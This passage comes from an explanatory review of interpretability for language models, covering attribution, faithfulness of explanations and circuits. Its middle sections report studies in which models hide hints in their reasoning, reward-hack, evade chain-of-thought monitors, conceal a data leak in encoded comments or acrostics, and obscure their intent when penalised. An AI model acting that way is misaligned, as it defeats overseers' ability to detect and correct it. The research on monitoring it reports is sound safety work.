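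TracLLM also narrows the search in stages. To find the five most important of 200 texts, it scores ten groups of 20, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats. It scores about 60 groups in total. In one test it found 89% of the malicious texts planted among the documents.

Tracing is also harder when a model reasons at length before answering. If the model has written "so the total is 42" in its reasoning, the final "42" depends mostly on that line, and the prompt gets little direct credit even if every number came from it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, trace credit from the answer back to the reasoning and then to the prompt. Their tool, FlashTrace, is more than 130 times faster than earlier methods, and even one step back through the reasoning made its scores more faithful. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies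 models that also read images, argues that a limited number of steps still leaves too much credit on the reasoning, so it adds up all the direct and indirect paths instead.

DeltaTrace can treat the reasoning and the answer as a single output. The scores then include the prompt's effect on both, but they no longer separate its effect on the answer from its effect on the reasoning.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace was better than FlashTrace at finding evidence in long texts, but neither did well on the hardest version of the task, where a question asked for eight separate facts. The 10% of prompt tokens ranked highest by DeltaTrace contained 13.6% of the relevant evidence, compared with 7.7% for FlashTrace and an average of about 10% for randomly chosen tokens.

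### Testing explanations by deletion

Researchers usually test attribution scores by deleting text. If $r$ is the set of top-ranked tokens and $f$ is the model's score for the original output, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(q) - f(q_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(q) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the important tokens should damage the output, and the sufficiency gap should be low because those tokens alone should be enough to produce it.

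Both tests run the model on text unlike anything in its training. A prompt like "screen ... week ... budget" may disrupt the model because it isn't a sentence, regardless of how much those words mattered to the original answer. Softer tests keep or blank out each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests can favor methods with higher average scores because they keep more of the prompt. A method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 60% of the words, while one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20%.

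Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. With this correction, no method dominated their sufficiency test on Llama and Mistral models, and their own method did well on comprehensiveness. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the test inputs are still unnatural.

A deletion test also favours methods that use deletion. When the test removes only the most important source, leave-one-out ranks first by definition. DeltaTrace has a similar advantage because its main test replaces tokens with the same marker the method uses. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared rankings from different tests. ContextCite came first at predicting how deletions would change the probability of an answer. TracLLM usually came first when the test was whether the model still answered correctly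 with only the top-ranked passages, or failed without them. The second kind of test seems more relevant to shoppers, who probably care more about whether the advice changed than about the probability of its exact wording.

### Which difficulties have eased

In 2024, Amara and colleagues listed 17 challenges for attribution on generated text. Six concern designing test data, four concern turning scores into a readable explanation, and seven concern evaluating explanations. Researchers have since made several of these problems easier.

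The two tokens of a word such as "Himalayas" ("Himal" and "ayas") can get different scores. Methods that score whole sentences avoid this problem, and DeltaTrace's token scores can be added up into scores for words or passages. Users must also decide where to draw the line between important and unimportant words. ContextCite's fitting procedure gives most sentences a score of zero, but users still have to choose how strongly it pushes scores towards zero. A word's effect can also depend on other words, and methods such as SPEX can now measure these joint effects in fairly long prompts.

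Reference data is less scarce than it was for questions with a known source. Test designers hide a fact in a long document and check whether an attribution method finds it, or use questions for which people have marked the supporting sentences. This data shows where the answer appears, but the model may not have used that passage to produce it. Open-ended advice rarely has a correct attribution to compare with.

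The handling of randomness has changed less, as nearly all of these methods still explain one stored answer. Trinh and colleagues avoided the issue by always taking the most probable token. Goethals and colleagues propose sorting many sampled answers into classes, which partly addresses it.

Researchers still rely on judgement for other items on the list. They have no agreed threshold for how much an output must change before the change counts as meaningful. They also find it hard to compare explanations of sentences of different lengths, or to change a sentence's grammar without affecting its meaning.

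### When the model has already learned the fact

A document in the prompt can get a low score because it is irrelevant or because the model learned the same information in training. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that correctly says a command works in an old version of a programming library. The page gets a low score if the model would give the same answer without it.

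To test this, they further trained three open-weight models on cybersecurity texts and compared attribution rankings before and after. Agreement between the rankings was low, from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also adapted four attribution methods to distinguish passages in the new training texts from other passages. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test itself may explain part of this failure, because its labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model relied on its training or on the prompt.

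A low score isn't necessarily wrong in such cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that caused a statement from sources that support it. The documentation page supports the answer but may not have caused it, so it would be a mistake to discard the page as evidence because of its low causal score.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

If an answer came from what the model learned in training, a user might want to know which training documents led to it. The direct test would be to retrain the model without a given document and see whether the answer became less likely. Repeating this for each document would take far too much computation with a large language model.

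Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They measure how the log-probability of an answer would change if a training document $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \log P(a \mid q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L(z)$ for its loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. The rightmost term shows how training on $z$ would push the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. The first term converts the resulting shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive value means that more weight on $z$ would make the answer more likely. The formula assumes a small change to a fully trained model, so it only roughly estimates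 the effect of removing the document from training.

The main obstacle is the size of $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries and would take up more than 100 exabytes, so researchers approximate it. They also need a gradient for every candidate document, each with as many numbers as the model has parameters. TracIn, an alternative that Kancharla mentions, avoids $H$ by following the effect of individual examples during training.

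Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the approach to models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating $H$ and searching only part of the training data. For an answer expressing a wish not to be shut down, the most influential texts for a small model mostly shared phrases with the answer, while those for the largest model shared themes, such as survival and AI systems with human emotions. A search for matching words would therefore miss some of the texts that influenced the largest model's answer.

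Searching for matching words takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training data within seconds for passages with the same wording as an answer from one of the institute's open models. Its developers warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer. If the phone answer contains "a new screen can cost half the price of the phone", a forum post with those words may be one of thousands that make the same point, in which case removing it from the training data would probably not change the answer.

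*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared a gradient-based method with standard keyword search on a model with 8 billion parameters, searching its full training set of more than 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact. The gradient-based method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact after one more training step on them. These influential passages often did not state the fact, though the overlap grew as models became larger and trained on more text.

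## Explanations that models write about themselves

Instead of using attribution scores, the shopper could ask the chatbot, "Why do you advise against it?" It would reply in seconds, perhaps with "Because the screen cracked within a week and repairs are expensive." In 2023 and 2024, natural-language explanations like this were the most common kind in NLP papers that used a large language model.

### Why people ask the model

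Asking a model to explain itself takes no technical skill and works on any model that accepts a question. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that many models are too large to run locally or are available only through a company's text interface. Researchers can't use methods that need parameters or gradients on those models.

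A model can also explain in two sentences a 300-token answer that would need 18,000 attribution scores. Users can ask follow-up questions, such as "Why not buy it and insure it?", without writing out the alternative answer. Singh and colleagues cite interviews in which physicians and policymakers strongly preferred explanations in the form of a dialogue.

Those preferences are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful. A model's training data contains many examples of people explaining why they distrust a phone with a cracked screen, so the model can give that reason whether or not the crack affected the advice.

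### Before the answer, with it or after it

How an explanation could relate to an answer depends on which came first. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning $r$ before the answer $a$. With $q$ as the prompt,

$$P(r, a \mid q) = P(r \mid q) \times P(a \mid q, r).$$

The model conditions its answer on both the prompt and the reasoning it has written, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model can write three sentences about repair costs and still base its answer on the brand name in the prompt.

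If the shopper asks for an explanation $e$ afterwards, the formula becomes

$$P(a, e \mid q) = P(a \mid q) \times P(e \mid q, a).$$

When a model gives its answer before explaining it, the probability of the answer isn't conditioned on the explanation. The explanation therefore can't have influenced the answer, although it may still correctly describe what did. Singh and colleagues consider such explanations especially likely to be made up, and describe chain of thought as generally more faithful.

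Many replies give the verdict and the reason together, as in "Avoid this phone, because its screen cracked within a week." The second formula still applies, because the model had already written "Avoid" when it began the reason. Asking for the reasons first turns the same reply into a short chain of thought.

Calderon and Reichart also distinguish extractive explanations, which quote part of the input, from abstractive ones, which the model writes in its own words. Some older NLP systems used extracts to prevent the answer from depending on anything outside the explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one network to select a few phrases from a beer review and a second to predict the reviewer's rating from those phrases alone. With a phone review, for example, a second network that sees only "the screen cracked within a week" can't use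 the brand name.

This guarantee doesn't extend to the selecting network, which processes the whole review and may have selected that phrase because of the brand. Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper on social attribution describes selectors that in effect make the decision and encode it in the words they select.

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) have a language model translate a problem into a program, which ordinary software then runs. This guarantees that the answer follows from the program, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program. The approach suits arithmetic and planning better than advice about phones, because nobody knows how to write such advice as a program.

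### Planting a hint

Researchers can rarely check an explanation against the true cause of an answer, because they don't know what it is. The hint test gets around this by adding a known cause. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model didn't choose the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

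The counts below are invented. They cover 1,000 questions with four options each.

| Answer once the hint is there | Questions | Explanations that credit the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 660 | not counted |
| Switched to the hinted option | 300 | 90 |
| Switched to one of the other two options | 40 | not counted |

The simplest disclosure rate is 90 out of 300, or 30%. But some of those 300 switches happened by chance, because the model samples its tokens at random. The model also switched to the two unhinted options 40 times, about 20 each, so about 20 of the 300 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well. If none of those 20 explanations credited the hint, the corrected rate is 90 out of 280, or 32%.

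The test leaves out the 660 unchanged answers, although the hint may have affected those too. It could have raised the probability of C from 5% to 40% without changing the model's choice. Researchers also have to decide what counts as crediting a hint. "The professor suggests C, but let me check" mentions the hint without giving it as a reason for the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made the test well known. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to write out their reasoning. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the researchers reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The team read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the feature that had caused the bias. The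 others typically argued for the wrong answer on its merits.

A low disclosure rate is good evidence that explanations omit a cause that changed the answers. A high rate is less informative because the test covers only the planted hint. For example, a model that always mentions a professor's opinion when it influences an answer might never mention the influence of a brand name.

### Cutting or altering the reasoning

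Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the chatbot reasons in five sentences before advising against the phone. A researcher deletes the last four and makes it answer immediately. If it still advises against the phone, the deleted sentences probably weren't needed. Or the researcher changes "a new screen costs $300" to "a new screen costs $3" and lets the chatbot continue from there. If its advice stays the same, the advice probably didn't depend on that step.

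Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on a model with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The results depended heavily on the task. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The team also replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, which gave the model the same room for computation without any content. Accuracy didn't improve, so the benefit on harder tasks seems to have come from what the model wrote. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

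An explanation can be accurate even if cutting it doesn't change the model's answer. The question may be easy enough for the model to work out the answer internally, perhaps by the same reasoning as in the text. Edits can also mislead. A model may change its answer because the edited text is odd, or it may notice the $3 screen, correct the error and carry on.

A chain of thought can pass this test and still fail the hint test. Many of the explanations that Turpin and colleagues read led step by step to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint that had shaped them. Cutting these explanations short might well have changed the answer, because the model was relying on the argument it had written.

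### Changing the question

If the model really advised against the phone because its screen was cracked, someone should be able to use that reason to predict its advice in other cases. The model should recommend an otherwise identical phone with an intact screen, and advise against a phone of a different brand if its screen is cracked.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a measurement. Their example is a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say "yes" about penguins. If it says "no", the explanation was a poor guide to the model, even though both answers are correct. The researchers had readers predict the model's answers to many such variations and calculated

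$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predictions that match the model's actual answers}}{\text{all predictions made from the explanation}}.$$

Precision was low for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

High precision should also be compared with the precision of guesses made without the explanation. Someone who has never seen the explanation can guess that a chatbot will recommend a phone with no faults, so only an improvement over such guesses shows that the explanation helped. Even an explanation that improves predictions may not describe how the model works. A model might respond to the word "cracked" itself and not to any idea of damage, and an explanation based on damage would still predict its behaviour until someone wrote "shattered".

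Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) make a broader version of this objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that tests that compare only inputs and outputs measure whether a model is consistent with itself. Faithfulness concerns the computation in between, which none of these tests observes. Passing such a test therefore doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, but failing one is still informative, since an explanation that contradicts the model's behaviour is of little use as an account of it.

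### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought before answering. These reasoning models depend on their written reasoning more than GPT-3.5 did, so one might expect that reasoning to be more faithful.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave six kinds of hint to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some were innocent, such as a user's suggestion, while others implied wrongdoing, such as an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Claude's chains that omitted the hint averaged about 2,000 tokens, longer than those that acknowledged it.

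In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the other way round. Some models repeatedly answered "yes" to both and wrote a coherent argument each time, sometimes changing the facts to fit the answer. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

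The two studies measure different things, so the same model can have 75% undisclosed hints and only 0.04% contradictory pairs. A hint gives the model an easy way to reach an answer without writing anything down. The paired questions detect only a bias strong enough to produce a contradiction, so a model could have many undisclosed influences and still pass.

How informative a chain of thought is seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach an answer from reasoning that merely justifies one. When a harmful task was made hard enough to require written steps, models could hide what they were doing only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. On this view, a chain of thought is informative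 when the problem is hard, while a hint that a model can use in a single step is close to the worst case. The argument holds only while hard problems still require written steps.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, suggest that this condition is weakening. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability is substantially lower than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Monitorability here means how well a second model can work out what Astra did by reading Astra's chain of thought.

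The tests come in three types. Some plant a hint or make another change and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps. The rest check whether the monitor can detect a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

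Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, as Astra more often wrote almost nothing, or nothing, before it answered. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap disappeared for longer ones. The gap remained on two tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions. On these tests, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 in a far less capable model.

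The results for final answers are more mixed. On the same health test, Astra's replies cited the planted material more often than Sol's. A chain of thought can therefore omit an influence that the answer acknowledges. On a different test, Astra's visible actions were easier to monitor only because it was worse at concealing a data leak. It put confidential figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

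These scores also depend on the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI staff read some of the missed cases by hand, they found that the monitor and the grader had disagreed about what needed the user's permission, and that Astra hadn't hidden anything. On impossible coding tasks, part of the gap arose because Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more often called it a way around the rules.

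A separate set of tests measures how well models can control their own reasoning. Each task pairs an exam question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Low scores are better, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%.

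In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and was told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The text had nothing to do with how the model found the answer. This is unsurprising when the task is to recall a single fact, but OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could. Related tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

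OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. If a task requires Astra to write out steps, those steps still seem to be visible in its text.

OpenAI's shorter accounts make the problem sound more artificial than it is. *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the findings largely to tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and the announcement of Astra mentions only such tests. But the drop in the planted-change tests appeared without any instruction to hide. The cause is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning during training, and it doesn't attribute the problem to the model's architecture. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to do without that reasoning.

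### Uses for an imperfect explanation

A monitor needs only enough clues to catch serious misbehaviour, and even an incomplete chain of thought often contains some. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one model to watch another for cheating on coding tasks. With access to the chain of thought, the monitor caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

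Chen, Benton and colleagues found almost the opposite when they trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a planted clue. The model exploited the clue on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The most likely explanation is again difficulty, since following a clue to a wrong answer takes no planning, whereas cheating on a large coding task does. Monitoring models through their explanations should therefore work best for elaborate misconduct and worst for simple biases, which would limit its use for detecting discrimination in loan or hiring decisions.

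Monitors can also combine sources of evidence. OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its employer's systems while doing a normal coding job and to keep the sabotage hidden. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only its reasoning, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. That monitor was designed to catch as much as possible, even if it raised false alarms. OpenAI's working system has to select which alerts page the security team, and Astra's sabotage sometimes didn't trigger an alert of the highest priority.

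Many users want to learn about the subject rather than the model. A student who asks why a proof works needs a correct argument, whether or not the model found the result that way. The shopper, too, can check that repairs are expensive and act on that. Singh and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a programmer, who needs help using generated code, and a doctor, who needs to know whether to trust a diagnosis. The doctor runs the same risk as the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

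### Training for more faithful explanations

Ordinary reinforcement learning helps somewhat. Chen, Benton and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers on hard problems, and at first it disclosed hints more often. The rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Rewarding explanations directly is riskier. Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, which made the explanations less faithful and the monitor nearly useless. OpenAI's claim that Astra was under no such pressure therefore matters, because the decline is harder to explain if the claim is right.

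Another approach is to remove the hidden influence. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same reasoning with and without a misleading suggestion. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks, and by 37% on average for kinds of bias that weren't in the training. The training reduced bias without teaching the model to disclose it, so the model's explanations might be as incomplete as before for influences that nobody thought to train against.

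In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on examples that openly attribute their answers to a misleading cue. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded following such cues. The model exploited the cues but usually wrote that it was doing so. Undisclosed exploits made up only 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model without the extra training. When a model was instead trained to resist the cues before reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 99%.

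OpenAI researchers have tried moving the disclosure out of the chain of thought. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues have a model write a separate report after its answer on whether it followed its instructions. They reward the report only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer, so the model has less reason to hide a shortcut than if the same grader judged both. OpenAI now names confessions and activation monitoring as possible supplements to reading Astra's reasoning. However, a confession comes after the answer, and someone has to judge its honesty during training. It is feasible to check whether the model broke a stated rule, but much harder to check whether a brand name swayed its advice.

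## Studying the computation inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation that turns a model's input into its output. Tests that only compare the input with the output can't show whether the model's stated reason matches that computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as reverse-engineering the computation.

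The main methods support different claims. A probe can show that information is present inside a model, and activation patching can show that a component affects the output. A circuit describes how several components work together to produce a behaviour. A sparse autoencoder provides candidate units for describing the model's computation.

### How a model repeats a made-up name

Suppose a review begins "The Velora Nyx has a superb battery" and ends "so I returned my Velora". The most likely next word is "Nyx". The name is invented, so the model has to get it from the prompt rather than from its training.

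Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token in the text and updates these activations layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately through thousands of units called neurons. If "Velora" and "Nyx" are single tokens, two heads are enough to repeat the name:

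1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Nyx" now also carries the information that "Velora" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "Velora" gives most weight to positions that follow an earlier "Velora". That leads it to "Nyx".
3. The induction head copies "Nyx" to the final position, which makes "Nyx" more likely as the next token.

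Anthropic researchers described this mechanism in very small models in 2021. It works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. The previous-token heads that Trott followed through training are one of its two parts.

### Probes

A linear probe estimates the probability that an activation vector $h$ has some property:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

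Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. To check the first step above, they could label thousands of positions by whether the previous token was "Velora", then train a probe on activations from an early layer. If the probe does well on new text, that information is easy to read from the activations.

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. The probe could find the same information ten layers after the induction head, where that information may no longer affect anything.

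This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as safety filters, which only have to be accurate. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, staff of the interpretability company Goodfire describe probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that check text token by token while the model runs.

### Activation patching

To find out whether the induction head matters, a researcher can run the model on a second prompt that says "The Velora Orb" where the first says "The Velora Nyx". Let $m$ be the model's raw score for "Nyx" minus its raw score for "Orb" as the next token. For the original prompt $x$ and the altered prompt $x'$, the patching effect of a component $c$ is

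$$E_c = m\big(x;\; h_c \leftarrow h_c(x')\big) - m(x).$$

To get the first term, the researcher runs the original prompt but replaces the component's activation with its activation from the altered prompt. Suppose $m$ is normally 4, which makes "Nyx" about 55 times as likely as "Orb". If patching the induction head lowers $m$ to 1, "Nyx" is only about three times as likely, and the head's effect is −3.

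The choice of altered prompt can hide an important component. "Velora" comes before the name in both prompts, so the previous-token head passes on almost the same information in both runs, and patching it changes almost nothing. Yet the induction head needs that information to find "Nyx". To detect the previous-token head, the researcher has to change the earlier word instead, for example by writing "The Solara Nyx". In *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the altered input largely defines the task.

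A small effect can also mean that another component does the same job. Models often have several induction heads, and one may take over when a researcher disables another. This is an example of the hydra effect, one of many problems that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects from earlier research.

### Circuits

A circuit for this behaviour would consist of the two heads and the connection between them. To test it, researchers leave the circuit running and replace all other activations, for instance with their averages over many prompts. They then calculate

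$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If these score 4, 3.4 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.85. This is a narrower idea than the faithfulness of explanations in general. It measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's preference for "Nyx", not whether the researcher has correctly described what each head does.

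In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also run the reverse test, disabling the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which should be close to zero. If the model still repeats the name without the two heads, the circuit is missing another route.

Researchers tested circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. The test left the attention heads running, so the circuit doesn't explain how information about "athlete" reaches the end of the sentence.

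Researchers studied how a model answers questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. The model never writes that step down, so reading its text would not reveal it.

Finding a circuit requires a score for every candidate part, and exact patching needs a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the scores together from a gradient:

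$$E_c \approx \big(h_c(x') - h_c(x)\big)^\top \nabla_{h_c} m(x).$$

Like gradient methods for prompts, this is less reliable for large changes. Averaging the gradient over several intermediate points helps.

### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads and neurons may be the wrong units to study. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, and one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many neurons.

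A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

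$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many or strong features. The researcher's choice of $\lambda$ affects which features training finds. Suppose one solution uses three features with strengths 2, 1 and 1 and has an error of 0.2, while another uses a single feature with strength 3 and has an error of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their losses are 0.6 and 0.8, so training pushes towards the solution with three features. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the losses are 1.8 and 1.7, so it pushes towards the solution with one.

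In the Velora example, researchers might look for a feature for "repeated product name" and trace how it affects the next token. A feature can lower the loss without affecting what the model writes, because the loss measures only how accurately activations are reconstructed. Researchers usually choose a feature's name by reading the passages that activate it most, so the name may not fit passages that activate it weakly.

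Autoencoders also lose information when they rebuild a model's activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder of the time at one layer made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but studying a circuit requires inserting them at many layers at once.

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a related method. It replaces a model's MLP blocks with a more readable component that imitates them, then traces the steps behind a particular output. The first demonstrations used an 18-layer model. The original method doesn't explain why an attention head attended to one position rather than another, which is the crucial step in repeating "Nyx". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*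 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to explain attention patterns.

Another recent method turns activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and a plausible description can be wrong, so the researchers checked the audit findings with other methods.

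### What changes in large models

The most obvious problem is how much computation these methods need. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and exact patching has to test every connection. Mueller and colleagues could run exact patching on GPT-2 small and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but had to rely on estimates for models with 2 or 8 billion. Autoencoders need separate training at each place in the model. Arora and colleagues compared neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoders that had 32,768 features at each place, eight times the number of values in the activations.

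Components also affect one another. The name in the review might depend on induction heads, grammar rules and brand names from training, but patching usually tests one component at a time. Mueller and colleagues point out that the effects of changing components separately may not predict the effect of changing several together. They offer this as one possible reason why exact patching did far worse than gradient estimates on the small Qwen model. Another is that they used fewer examples for exact patching because it was so slow.

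Long answers make redundancy worse. If a model has written "Velora Nyx" six times in its reasoning, an induction head can copy the name from any of them, so patching one may change nothing. A circuit also typically explains the prediction of only one token. An answer of 300 tokens after 2,000 tokens of reasoning involves 2,300 predictions, and researchers have no standard way to combine that many circuits into one explanation of the answer.

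New architectures add complications. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, so a given neuron runs only on some tokens. *Architecture, Not Scale* found that the design of the attention mechanism can also change how concentrated a circuit is. Companies don't publish the architectures of many leading models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether new results apply to these models, though some probably do.

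### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

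He attributes much of the apparent mess to neurons that started with one function and gradually took on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Some of the rest came from poor tools. A neuron for the Titanic was often active because the next word was "boat", but its functions seemed unrelated because the tool had analysed only the preceding words.

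The idea is plausible, but it makes it easier to find a connection between almost any two jobs after the fact. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model:

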